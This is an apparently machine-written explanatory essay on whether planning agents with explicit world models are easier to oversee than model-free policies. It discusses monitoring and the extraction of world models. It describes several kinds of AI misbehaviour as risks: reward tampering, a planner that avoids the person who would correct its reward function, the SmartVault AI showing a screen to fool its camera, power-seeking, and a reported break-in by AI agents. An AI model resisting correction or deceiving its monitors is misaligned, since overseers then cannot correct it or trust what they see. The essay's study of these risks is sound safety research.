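# Are planning agents with explicit world models easier to oversee than model-free policies?

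## The two kinds of agent and what overseeing them means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from reward how to act. Agents fall into two broad kinds. A planning agent has a world model, which is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, given a state and an action. It uses this model to compare the predicted consequences of different actions before choosing one. A model-free policy has no separate world model built in and maps situations to actions based on the reward those actions earned in training. A planning agent may be easier to oversee, because people might be able to inspect the futures it compares. How far this is true depends on when the agent uses its model, what form the model takes, and which part of oversight is being considered.

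Robotics uses both approaches, along with many mixtures of the two. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from structured, model-based pipelines to end-to-end systems that turn sensor readings directly into actions. The autonomous machines it shows already in use include a delivery robot, which makes a convenient example.

### A parcel that nobody wants

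Suppose the robot is on its way to a customer's door. At each moment it is in some state (its position, its battery charge, whether it has a parcel on board) and it takes an action, such as turning left or waiting. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number: say 10 for handing over the parcel and 0 for everything else. The rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state is its policy. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal version, in which the value of taking action a in state s is an expected sum,

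Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes this sum as large as possible. The true environment has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, and a world model is a learned approximation to it, usually with a predictor of reward attached.

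Now the customer cancels. A planning robot that receives the news puts 0 where the 10 used to be, runs the trip through its model, and arrives at a value of 0 before its wheels have turned. The simplest model-free robot has only a stored, or "cached", value for setting out, built up over many paid deliveries. After each trip it moves that value V a fraction α of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

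V ← V + α(r − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. With V at 10, α at 0.1 and a reward of 0, each worthless trip leaves nine-tenths of the old value in place, so V falls to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. After ten worthless trips it is still about 3.5. If staying at the depot is worth 2, and the robot always takes the option with the higher stored value, it will set out sixteen times before it stays at home. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, state the general rule: a model-free system cannot adjust to a change until it has directly experienced the consequences. (Psychologists run the same test on animals under the name of outcome devaluation.)

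The example slightly overstates the planner's advantage. The planner needs the news in a form that its reward calculation can use, and a reward predictor trained without cancellations may well go on predicting 10. A model-free robot can also turn round immediately if its inputs include a "cancelled" flag and its training included cancelled orders, because live and cancelled orders are then different states with different stored values. The contrast is sharp only for changes that training did not cover, but an overseer has most reason to worry about those changes.

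### Where the agent uses its model

An agent can use a world model when choosing an action or earlier, during training. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the first decision-time planning, in which the agent searches possible futures when it has to choose. The second is background planning, in which the model generates imaginary experience to train a policy, which then chooses the actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between optimization at decision time and a reactive policy trained in imagined rollouts (simulated runs of states and actions). Only an agent that plans at decision time is a planning agent in the sense defined above. According to Murphy, decision-time planning lets engineers train the model without any reward and then use it to optimize any reward they choose, which helps when the constraints on a task keep changing, but it is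 much slower.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans at decision time. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), it simulates 800 continuations before every move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. Dreamer plans in the background. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a world model generates short imagined trajectories, a "critic" network learns to judge them, and an "actor" network learns to choose actions that lead to good ones. In the real environment, Dreamer samples from the actor "without lookahead planning". A delivery robot built this way could in principle unlearn the cancelled trip by retraining on imagined journeys alone, but until someone runs that retraining, it acts on the old policy as the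 model-free robot does.

Other agents have no explicit model at any stage. Examples are IMPALA and PPO, which Hafner and colleagues call a standard algorithm of the field. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) uses IMPALA as its example of an agent that does not plan. It also describes an in-between class of agents that plan implicitly. Its example is DRC, a recurrent network that has neither a world model nor a planner but performs better when it gets more computation before acting. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, have since found plans inside DRC. Dreamer does not fit neatly into any of these classes because it has a learned model but acts without it.

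An overseer cannot infer from the label "model-based" that an agent has a plan at run time. Moerland and colleagues define model-based reinforcement learning as any method that uses a model, known or learned, and also learns a general policy or value function. Dreamer and MuZero both fit this definition. The term "world model" is no more reliable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

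In robotics, a "world action model" learns to predict future video together with the robot's actions. Most such systems first generate the video and then act on it. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept video prediction during training but removed it at run time. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than fifty two-armed tasks, the resulting system succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two variants that generated the video before acting. Removing video prediction from training as well reduced success to 83.8%. The system without run-time prediction also responded more than four times as fast as existing systems that generate video first. The paper studied performance, not oversight, but if generating the video takes time and adds almost nothing to the score, engineers have a good reason to remove the part an overseer would most want to inspect.

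Other systems still use predicted futures when they act. In *GlanceWAM* (2026), the robot occasionally generates a prediction of the future and keeps it while acting, and *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (2026) uses predicted futures to choose among candidate actions. The name "world action model" therefore covers both robots that have a predicted future available when they act and robots that don't, so an overseer has to check each system individually.

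### One decision by tree search

What a plan consists of is easiest to see in a single decision by tree search, the method MuZero uses. Put the delivery robot at a street corner, where it can carry on or turn back. MuZero first converts its recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that forms the root of a tree. Then it runs its simulations, each of which starts at the root and works downwards. At every point already in the tree, the simulation follows the action with the highest score. Leaving out one slowly changing term, the score is

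score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average outcome of action a so far, n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that went through a, N is the sum of n(a) over all actions at that point, and c is a constant. P(a) is the policy prior, a learned guess at good actions that guides which branches the search examines first. The search explores an action either because it has turned out well or because the prior favours it and few simulations have tried it.

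Eventually the simulation reaches an action it has not tried from that point, and the tree expands by one node. The world model predicts the reward for that action and the hidden state that follows. A second network estimates the new state's value and gives a prior over the next actions. The search then backs the result up the tree by adding the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and averaging the total into Q for each action on the way. If four earlier simulations of "carry on" averaged 6 and a fifth returns 1, the average drops to 5. When the simulations run out, the agent chooses an action according to how often the search visited each one. It takes that action, observes what happens and searches afresh, so, as Chung and colleagues point out, it may not follow the sequence of moves that looked best in one search.

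This planner is a hybrid because two of its components, the policy prior and the learned value, come from past training, much like the model-free robot's cached number. Murphy explains that in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, the prior controls how broad the search is and the value controls how deep it has to go. Both can carry an old habit into a new plan. Suppose the customer's door is forty steps away and the search looks ten steps ahead. The simulation stops well short of the door, so the planner relies on a value network trained on paid deliveries. That network still gives the old value of 10, even though someone has set the reward for this parcel to 0.

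The prior can do similar damage. Say it gives "carry on" a weight of 0.99 and "turn back" 0.01, and that both average outcomes stand at 0. By the formula above, the search will send nearly a hundred simulations down "carry on" before it tries "turn back" once. With MuZero's Atari budget of 50 simulations it would never look. (Random noise in the choice of branches softens this, and MuZero adds some during its board-game training.)

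In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) compared full MuZero with agents that used no search when acting, across a range of games and control tasks, and found a gap of only 7.4 percentage points in normalized score. Search when acting was crucial in just two of their environments, Go on a small board and swinging up a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already noticed that MuZero's policy network played Atari well by itself, and suggested that it had absorbed the benefits of search during training. These results suggest that much of MuZero's competence is in the policy network, which provides no search tree for an overseer to read, although similar scores do not prove that the agent would choose the same actions with and without search.

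### What it means to oversee an agent

Oversight here means the ability of a person or a tool to foresee, examine and correct what an agent does. An agent can be easier to oversee in at least three ways: people can predict its behaviour, they can audit its reasons, or it keeps the intended goal in new conditions. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Chung and colleagues define prediction as estimating, from the agent's current state and action, the probability of some feature of its future, such as whether a self-driving car will run a red light within the next minute. The complete policy is not enough to answer such a question, because it specifies only what the agent would do in each state, and nobody yet knows which states will come. An overseer can estimate those states by running the agent inside a separate world model. For example, *DreamTest* (2026) adapts a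 Dreamer-style model to imitate a trained agent's actions and estimate whether a given starting configuration would end in failure. Because the tester supplies the world model, the agent does not need to have one.

Human predictions have a known bias. People seem to expect others to plan unless they have a strong reason not to. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which somebody took the same route home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. Of those who saw the route taken twice, 94% predicted that the traveller would use the shortcut, as did 86% of those who saw it taken eight times. Yet in an earlier virtual-maze study that they cite, most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. If people have the same bias when they watch machines, which these experiments did not test, a supervisor of the model-free delivery robot would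 expect it to turn round when the order was cancelled, and would be wrong sixteen times.

To audit an agent's reasons, an overseer needs a record of the options it compared, the consequences it predicted and the scores it gave them. MuZero's search produces all of these, but in a form that people cannot read. Its training does not require hidden states to match the real state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that lead to accurate planning. The robot's search tree would therefore contain visit counts, values and predicted rewards attached to lists of numbers, with no recognizable street. Dreamer's model is much easier to read. Given five frames of context and a sequence of actions, it can produce 45 further frames of video showing, for example,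 a maze or a walking robot. But Dreamer's actor does not consult such predictions when it acts, so there is no plan for an overseer to inspect.

An agent can plan with a model whose states are readable. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations, and found that its model became slightly more accurate while its behaviour stayed much the same. This suggests that, at least in the environments they tried, unreadable states are more a design choice than a requirement of planning. But a decoded picture shows only what the model predicts will happen, not why the value network gave that future a high score.

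The remaining question is whether the agent keeps the intended goal when conditions change. If every customer left the porch light on during training, the robot may have learned to take parcels to lit porches. In a new district, it will then avoid traffic and climb kerbs competently but deliver to the wrong house. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. It can also happen to a planner with an accurate world model if its reward predictor has learned to favour lit porches. An overseer might predict exactly which porch the robot will visit, and see its high score in the search tree, while the goal is still wrong. Conversely, a robot that always finds the right customer may take a route that nobody could have forecast.

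## The argument from separate, inspectable parts

The usual argument for planning agents starts from how engineers build them. A delivery robot that plans has separate components for forecasting, scoring and search, so an engineer can work on one without changing the others. The argument has four premises.

- Premise 1: A planning agent consists of a world model, an objective and a search, and its actions depend on nothing else.
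- Premise 2: People can check, edit or constrain each part by itself.
- Premise 3: If every part passes its own check, the agent will behave acceptably.
- Premise 4: A model-free policy has no such parts, because whatever it has learned about the world and about reward sits in the same weights.
- Conclusion: People can oversee a planning agent more easily than a model-free policy.

Premise 2 has practical appeal. An engineer can check the model by running it on last week's trips and comparing the forecasts with what happened. She can edit the objective by changing a number, and constrain the search by barring every route through a playground. With a model-free robot, she would have to retrain the policy, without knowing what else the retraining altered, or add an external filter. Banker and Mesbah (2025) make an engineering version of this case in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based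 Control*. They favour agents built from adaptable models of a system's dynamics, costs and constraints, partly because such models can incorporate what engineers already know and help explain the agent's decisions.

But an engineer may know exactly where the world model sits in memory and what updates it, and still be unable to read any of its predictions, as with MuZero's hidden states. Knowing the location is enough to replace or disconnect the model, though auditing it also requires being able to read its predictions.

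### LeCun's architecture

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts later states, a cost module scores them, an actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

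When the agent plans, the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total and adjust the sequence until the total is low. The agent then carries out the first action, or the first few, and plans again. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the model and part of the cost.

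The cost of a state s is a weighted sum,

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are "intrinsic" costs, such as low battery or excessive force, which engineers fix in advance. The TC terms come from a trained critic that predicts future intrinsic costs. LeCun argues that writing an objective is simpler than programming a whole behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find new ways to meet the objective when conditions change. He requires the intrinsic terms to be immutable to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

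The configurator, however, sets the weights and can change them. Suppose the cost module assigns 5 to the road and 2 to a short cut through a playground, based on travel time, and an intrinsic term adds 10 for driving among children. With a weight of 1 on that term, the playground totals 12 and the robot takes the road. If the configurator lowers the weight to 0.2, the playground totals 4 and the robot drives through it, even though the immutable term itself has not changed. An audit of the cost module would therefore have to include the configurator.

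The architecture also has a mode that skips planning. Because planning occupies the agent's only world model, LeCun suggests training a reactive policy to imitate the planner's choices, so that the agent can "compile" a skill and carry it out without careful planning. The agent then works much like a model-free policy on the tasks it performs most often.

LeCun has kept to the main claim since. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Brown University (2026) reported that in an April 2026 lecture he called acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. In his slides for that lecture, titled *World Models*, he adds guardrail costs, which score the states along an imagined sequence, while a task cost scores its end. He also advises researchers to replace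 reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the forecast.

In the same slides, LeCun rejects world models that simulate the world or generate video. He wants them to predict in an abstract representation space, where they can ignore unpredictable detail. This may well improve long-range forecasts, but a supervisor can't read the predictions unless somebody builds a decoder.

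In October 2026, LeCun told a journalist that recent incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed leaky sandboxes and described the agents as "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". These agents were not the kind of planner LeCun advocates, but if he is right about them, the example is awkward for objective-driven design. A planner that follows its objective exactly will also break into a website if that helps achieve the objective and no guardrail cost covers it.

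### What to write in the objective

The most detailed reply to LeCun accepts his architecture and goes after the cost module. Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, starts from three of LeCun's suggested intrinsic costs: hunger, pain and a drive for curiosity. Take hunger, in the form of a battery reading. If the world model predicts that people may decline to recharge the robot, then plans that secure a power supply without anyone's permission will score well. Removing the hunger term does not help much, because control, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, including harmless ones like designing a better solar cell. (The usual name for this is instrumental convergence.)

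LeCun also suggests social cost terms, such as a low cost for perceiving joy in nearby people. His paper describes these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would be implemented. He supposes that people rate video frames for whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain, praising the robot and so on. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the cost module. Byrnes then imagines people strapped to beds on heroin drips, deliriously thanking the machine. The frozen network might well give that scene the highest scores for joy, company and praise, and zero for pain.

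Any learned score will be wrong somewhere, and planning makes this worse. The frozen network must evaluate scenes unlike those in its training data, and the critic must evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. A search through a wide range of plans selects those that score well, including some that score well only because the network or the critic is wrong about them. Byrnes concludes that engineers could not simply patch such errors as they found them, since nobody yet knows how to make a network robust to inputs selected in this way.

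Premise 2 mostly holds despite this objection. The objective is in a known place, but nobody knows what to write there. LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable also makes oversight harder. It rules out external modification as well as learning, so an overseer who finds a mistake in the intrinsic cost cannot correct it in the running agent. However, the objection is weaker for agents that can do little. A delivery robot that can only drive, wait and unlock a hatch has few ways to secure its own power supply. Byrnes's reply is also not an argument for model-free policies, because somebody has to write a reward for those too.

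### Guarantees relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) take separation further and ask for quantitative guarantees. In their scheme, a mathematical world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas a specification about harm concerns outcomes.

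In this scheme the world model is part of the safety apparatus, and the agent need not have one. Dalrymple and colleagues say they are agnostic about how developers produce the core AI system, which may remain uninterpretable. A model-free delivery robot would qualify if the verifier could show that, according to the world model, its actions never lead to a collision. The proposal therefore supports using explicit world models for oversight, and only indirectly supports agents that plan. *SafePred* (2026), a small example without the proofs, describes a guardrail for computer-using agents. The guardrail uses a world model to predict possible future states and so recognize long-term risks.

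Each part must meet demanding standards. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0 (no model, with all assumptions implicit in the training data) to Level 5 (no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator, presumably including MuZero's model, is at Level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models in full, and Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Verifiers have a separate scale, which runs to 10. Strong guarantees begin only at Level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible states it has not yet covered.

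Even a perfect proof says nothing about errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee for 100 steps is about 90%. For 1,000 steps, or some seventeen minutes of a robot that decides once a second, it is about 37%. This is only a lower limit, and many errors would do no harm, but it shows how demanding a long guarantee is. (Theorems about wrong models give finer versions of this calculation.)

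Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the doubt that anyone could build an accurate enough model of something as complicated as a city street. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument establishes less than the scheme needs, because an accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can audit.

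They concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The resulting model is easy to read, but if it allows a pedestrian to step in any direction at any moment, a robot on a crowded pavement may be provably safe only if it stays still.

The specification raises Byrnes's problem again. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every case, and a measurable stand-in may track harm well until a system starts optimizing for it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially when the system is strong at optimization or planning. As one precaution, they require the specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and has no higher score to pursue.

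### Judging plans by the current reward function

A planner can also go wrong by changing its own objective. Suppose the delivery robot can reach the memory that stores its reward function, and one available plan is to rewrite the function so that every state gives a reward of 1,000. If the planner maximizes the reward it will eventually receive, it will choose this plan over making a delivery, which gives a reward of 10.

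*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy called current-reward-function optimization, which it traces to designs by Schmidhuber in 2007. The planner still predicts future states, but scores all of them with the reward function it has now. In symbols, it replaces

R₀(s₀) + R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + …

with

R₀(s₀) + R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + …

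where Rₖ is the reward function installed at step k. Under R₀, a future in which the robot has rewritten its memory and left the parcel on board is worth 0. The robot delivers the parcel. The method depends on separate parts, because the agent has to predict a state first and score it afterwards. A simple model-free agent learns from whatever reward arrives, so if it ever stumbled on the rewrite during training, the 1,000s would reinforce it.

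A method meant to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function can also give it an incentive to stop people from correcting that function. Suppose the dispatcher plans to install a new function that sends the robot to a different district. A planner that takes this into account will predict that it will stop making today's deliveries after the change. That future scores poorly under today's function, so the best plan is to stay away from the dispatcher. Everitt and colleagues reach the same result in an example with rocks and diamonds, where the optimal agent of this kind avoids the user, preserves its initial reward function and gathers rocks.

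They also describe a version that ignores the coming change and plans as if the current function would choose all later actions too. This planner forecasts the same actions whether or not an update happens, so it has no incentive to avoid the dispatcher. However, its forecasts are wrong whenever an update is coming, and the robot may start trips that it will abandon after the update.

Both versions protect only the reward function. They do nothing about a plan that leaves the function intact and feeds it misleading evidence.

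### The missing diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) build the central example of *Eliciting latent knowledge* around such a plan. In the example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, to protect a diamond. Christiano and colleagues note that the planner already uses current-reward-function optimization.

The AI has a learned model that predicts what the camera will show, given its recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions. People cannot follow the more complicated action sequences, but they can judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome seems good. A second model learns to predict these human judgements. The AI then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage the second model rates highly, and carries it out.

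Now compare three plans. The third uses a trick mentioned in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a later post on the same problem.

| Plan | Predicted camera view | Human judgement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | Empty pedestal | Bad | A thief takes the diamond |
| Lock the door | Diamond on pedestal | Good | The diamond is safe |
| Put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera | Diamond on pedestal | Good | A thief takes the diamond |

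Nothing in the search favors locking the door over using the screen, and if a clever thief can pick the lock, the search will choose the screen. Every part would still pass its own check. The predictor is accurate, since the camera will show a diamond. The second model correctly reproduces people's judgments of the footage, and the search finds a plan with a high score. This is a counterexample to premise 3. The failure comes from how the parts are connected, because the judges see only the camera view and the search can choose actions that make that view misleading.

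More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues object that a sophisticated enough plan could fool every camera, and that it would be dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the screen goes up, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow. The proposal is to add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully on hard ones.

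The hope can fail because training on the easy cases cannot distinguish between two possible reporters. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. The other answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. People are right on the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers there. On the screen plan, the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

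Christiano and colleagues count a training method as failing if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their example therefore shows that separate parts do not guarantee safety, but not how often real training would produce the second reporter. The example also offers some hope for overseeing planning agents, because the information the overseer needs is somewhere in the predictor and she at least knows which network to search. In a model-free vault controller, the same knowledge might be spread through the policy, or might be absent if reward alone was enough to teach it the trick.

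### The case for model-free learning

An overseer could avoid the screen plan by not building planners of this kind. Christiano described one way to do this in 2017, a scheme for making model-free reinforcement learning "benign" that combines reward learning, robustness and deliberation.

The scheme begins with a person whom everyone accepts as a benign overseer. Reward learning turns the overseer's judgements into a reward function, which trains an agent that is faster but less capable than the overseer. Robustness means that the agent stays benign in situations unlike its training, though it may become incompetent there. In the deliberation step, the overseer gets, say, an hour to think about each judgement and can consult the agent thousands of times in that hour. The person and agents together are slower than the agent alone but more capable than the person or the agent separately. Together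 they become the overseer for a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats.

The argument for safety is an induction. A benign overseer produces a benign new agent if reward learning and robustness work, and that agent produces a benign, stronger overseer if the deliberation process works. Christiano acknowledged that a small chance of failure at each round might grow exponentially over many rounds. He gave the strategy a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", of eventually producing benign agents as capable as the best model-free ones. He named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty.

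Oversight here happens during training and doesn't require anyone to read a plan. Christiano singled out model-based learning with extensive planning as a likely obstacle for the programme, plausibly because the overseer judges behaviour the agent shows in training, while a planner can form a new strategy later, when it acts.

An agent with a short horizon and no search can arrive at fewer strategies that its designers did not expect. If four actions are available at each step, an agent that looks one step ahead compares 4 options, while a planner that looks ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to search. Setting up the screen takes effort now and brings a reward several steps later, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward will never choose it.

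However, a model-free policy does not always have a short horizon. Its value function can add up rewards far into the future, so the policy can learn a trick that takes many steps if training rewarded it. Without search, though, the policy cannot easily work out such a trick if training never rewarded it. This limitation helps an overseer who watched the training closely, but it helps less if training ran for millions of episodes unobserved. A short horizon also makes an agent less capable, since a robot that looks one step ahead will not recharge before a long trip.

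In their vault report, Christiano and colleagues consider the suggestion to avoid planners. They worry that selecting plans by predicted consequences will prove very effective. In that case, somebody is likely to deploy such systems despite the risks, and the problem will still need a solution.

### Assumptions that need experiments

Several steps in these arguments depend on how trained agents behave. Premise 1 assumes that the parts remain separate after training. Banker and Mesbah suggest using model-free learning to compensate for an inaccurate model. But if reward adjusts the model's own parameters, the model may learn to predict whatever leads to good actions, whether or not it will happen. Researchers can test whether the parts are still separate by changing one, such as the reward, and measuring whether behaviour changes as the edit implies and in no other way.

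Premise 2 assumes that people make better decisions when they see an agent's forecasts. An experiment could test this by comparing supervisors who see the predicted consequences with supervisors who see only the proposed action, with some bad plans that look good included. For the vault, the corresponding test would train a reporter on easy questions and check whether it honestly answers hard ones to which the experimenters already know the answers.

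A model with a high average score on recorded trips may still be inaccurate on the plans that a search selects, because the search may favour unusual plans on which the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

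The case for model-free policies needs testing too. If it is right, a planner given the same task and the same flawed reward as a policy without search will find harmful strategies that the policy misses, and this difference will grow as the planner searches further ahead. If trained policies find the same strategies just as often, the overseer loses a readable forecast and gets no benefit from leaving out the planner.

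## Mathematical results on world models and their errors

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone contain enough information to rebuild a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. The argument for planning agents assumed that a model-free policy gives an overseer no world model to check, which is therefore only partly true. Other theorems concern the damage an inaccurate model can do when an agent optimizes against it. They apply both to planners and to model-free policies that learned in a simulator.

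### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The extraction theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the true state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and is given a goal, and it chooses actions without randomness. A simple goal specifies a desired state or action and whether it should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence ("eventually reach the depot, then dock with the charger") or a set of alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

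The agent must also be competent. On every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The authors call this a regret bound, and δ the maximum failure rate.

Suppose an overseer wants to know how likely the delivery robot is to get up a certain kerb on a given attempt. She gives it a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left and then get up the kerb at most k times in 20 attempts, or turn right and get up it more than k times in 20. The turn doesn't affect the climbing and only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing. A competent robot picks the more likely alternative. As the overseer raises k, the first alternative becomes more likely, and at some point the robot switches from turning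 right to turning left.

If the true probability of a successful climb is 0.7, the chance of at most 13 successes in 20 attempts is 39% and the chance of at most 14 is 58%. The best possible robot therefore switches at k = 14. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by 20, giving an estimate of 0.675. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late. With δ at 0.5, it could switch at 13, 14 or 15, giving an estimate between 0.625 and 0.725. The overseer obtains a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

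Write p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate. The theorem states that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of twenty attempts has depth 41. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at that depth and at most 0.034 at depth 401. Even a robot that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 401 must encode this probability to within about 0.10.

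The bound is much less useful for rare events, and rare accidents are often what an overseer most wants to know about. If a manoeuvre causes a collision once in a thousand attempts, the error bound at depth 41 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, seven times the probability of a collision. The recovered model could therefore assign zero probability to a collision and still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced, and deeper goals reduced it to 0.031. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.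 Every agent was a planner with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model but does not test whether model-free training produces one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tests model-free agents using their value functions instead of their choices. In simplified terms, an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If driving forward has a value of 8.1, the discount is 0.9 and there is no immediate reward, then the next state must have a value of 9. Values for several goals together can narrow down which state that is. For an agent that had learned to move a simulated jointed arm to four targets, the value estimates were only roughly right, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. The arm's movements were deterministic, and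 the method requires access to the agent's values, but the result shows that an accurate world model can be extracted from an agent after ordinary model-free training.

### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to encode any transition probabilities. To maximize its chance of being on the pavement one step from now, a robot has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove this using an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an overseer can't infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. This is a problem for the proposal to make agents safer by giving them short horizons, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that an overseer can recover a world model from such agents.

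The theorem also applies only partly to specialists, because a robot that only delivers parcels has not shown that it can reach arbitrary goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent does well on long tasks built from a limited set of actions, its policy encodes a partial model that covers those actions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case requirement with good average performance, but points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

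*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem, with a weaker guarantee, to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that chose between the two kerb alternatives by coin toss would always reach at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would carry no information.

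Cifuentes also covers agents that cannot see the true state, though here the theorem shows less than its title suggests. The test goals still refer to true states. After its first choice, an optimal agent can move at random, because it will eventually come across the kerb often enough. It only needs to calculate which alternative is likelier. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent may be optimal without encoding the true probabilities at all.

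Nayebi shows another way in which partial observation can hide a model. Two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet in every case. For example, a robot may bet that a lift will arrive whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, the overseer has to offer the robot a choice between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that do not receive their task as an input. These agents have only their own history to use, so any information about the world has to be in their memory.

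### A model in principle and a model to read

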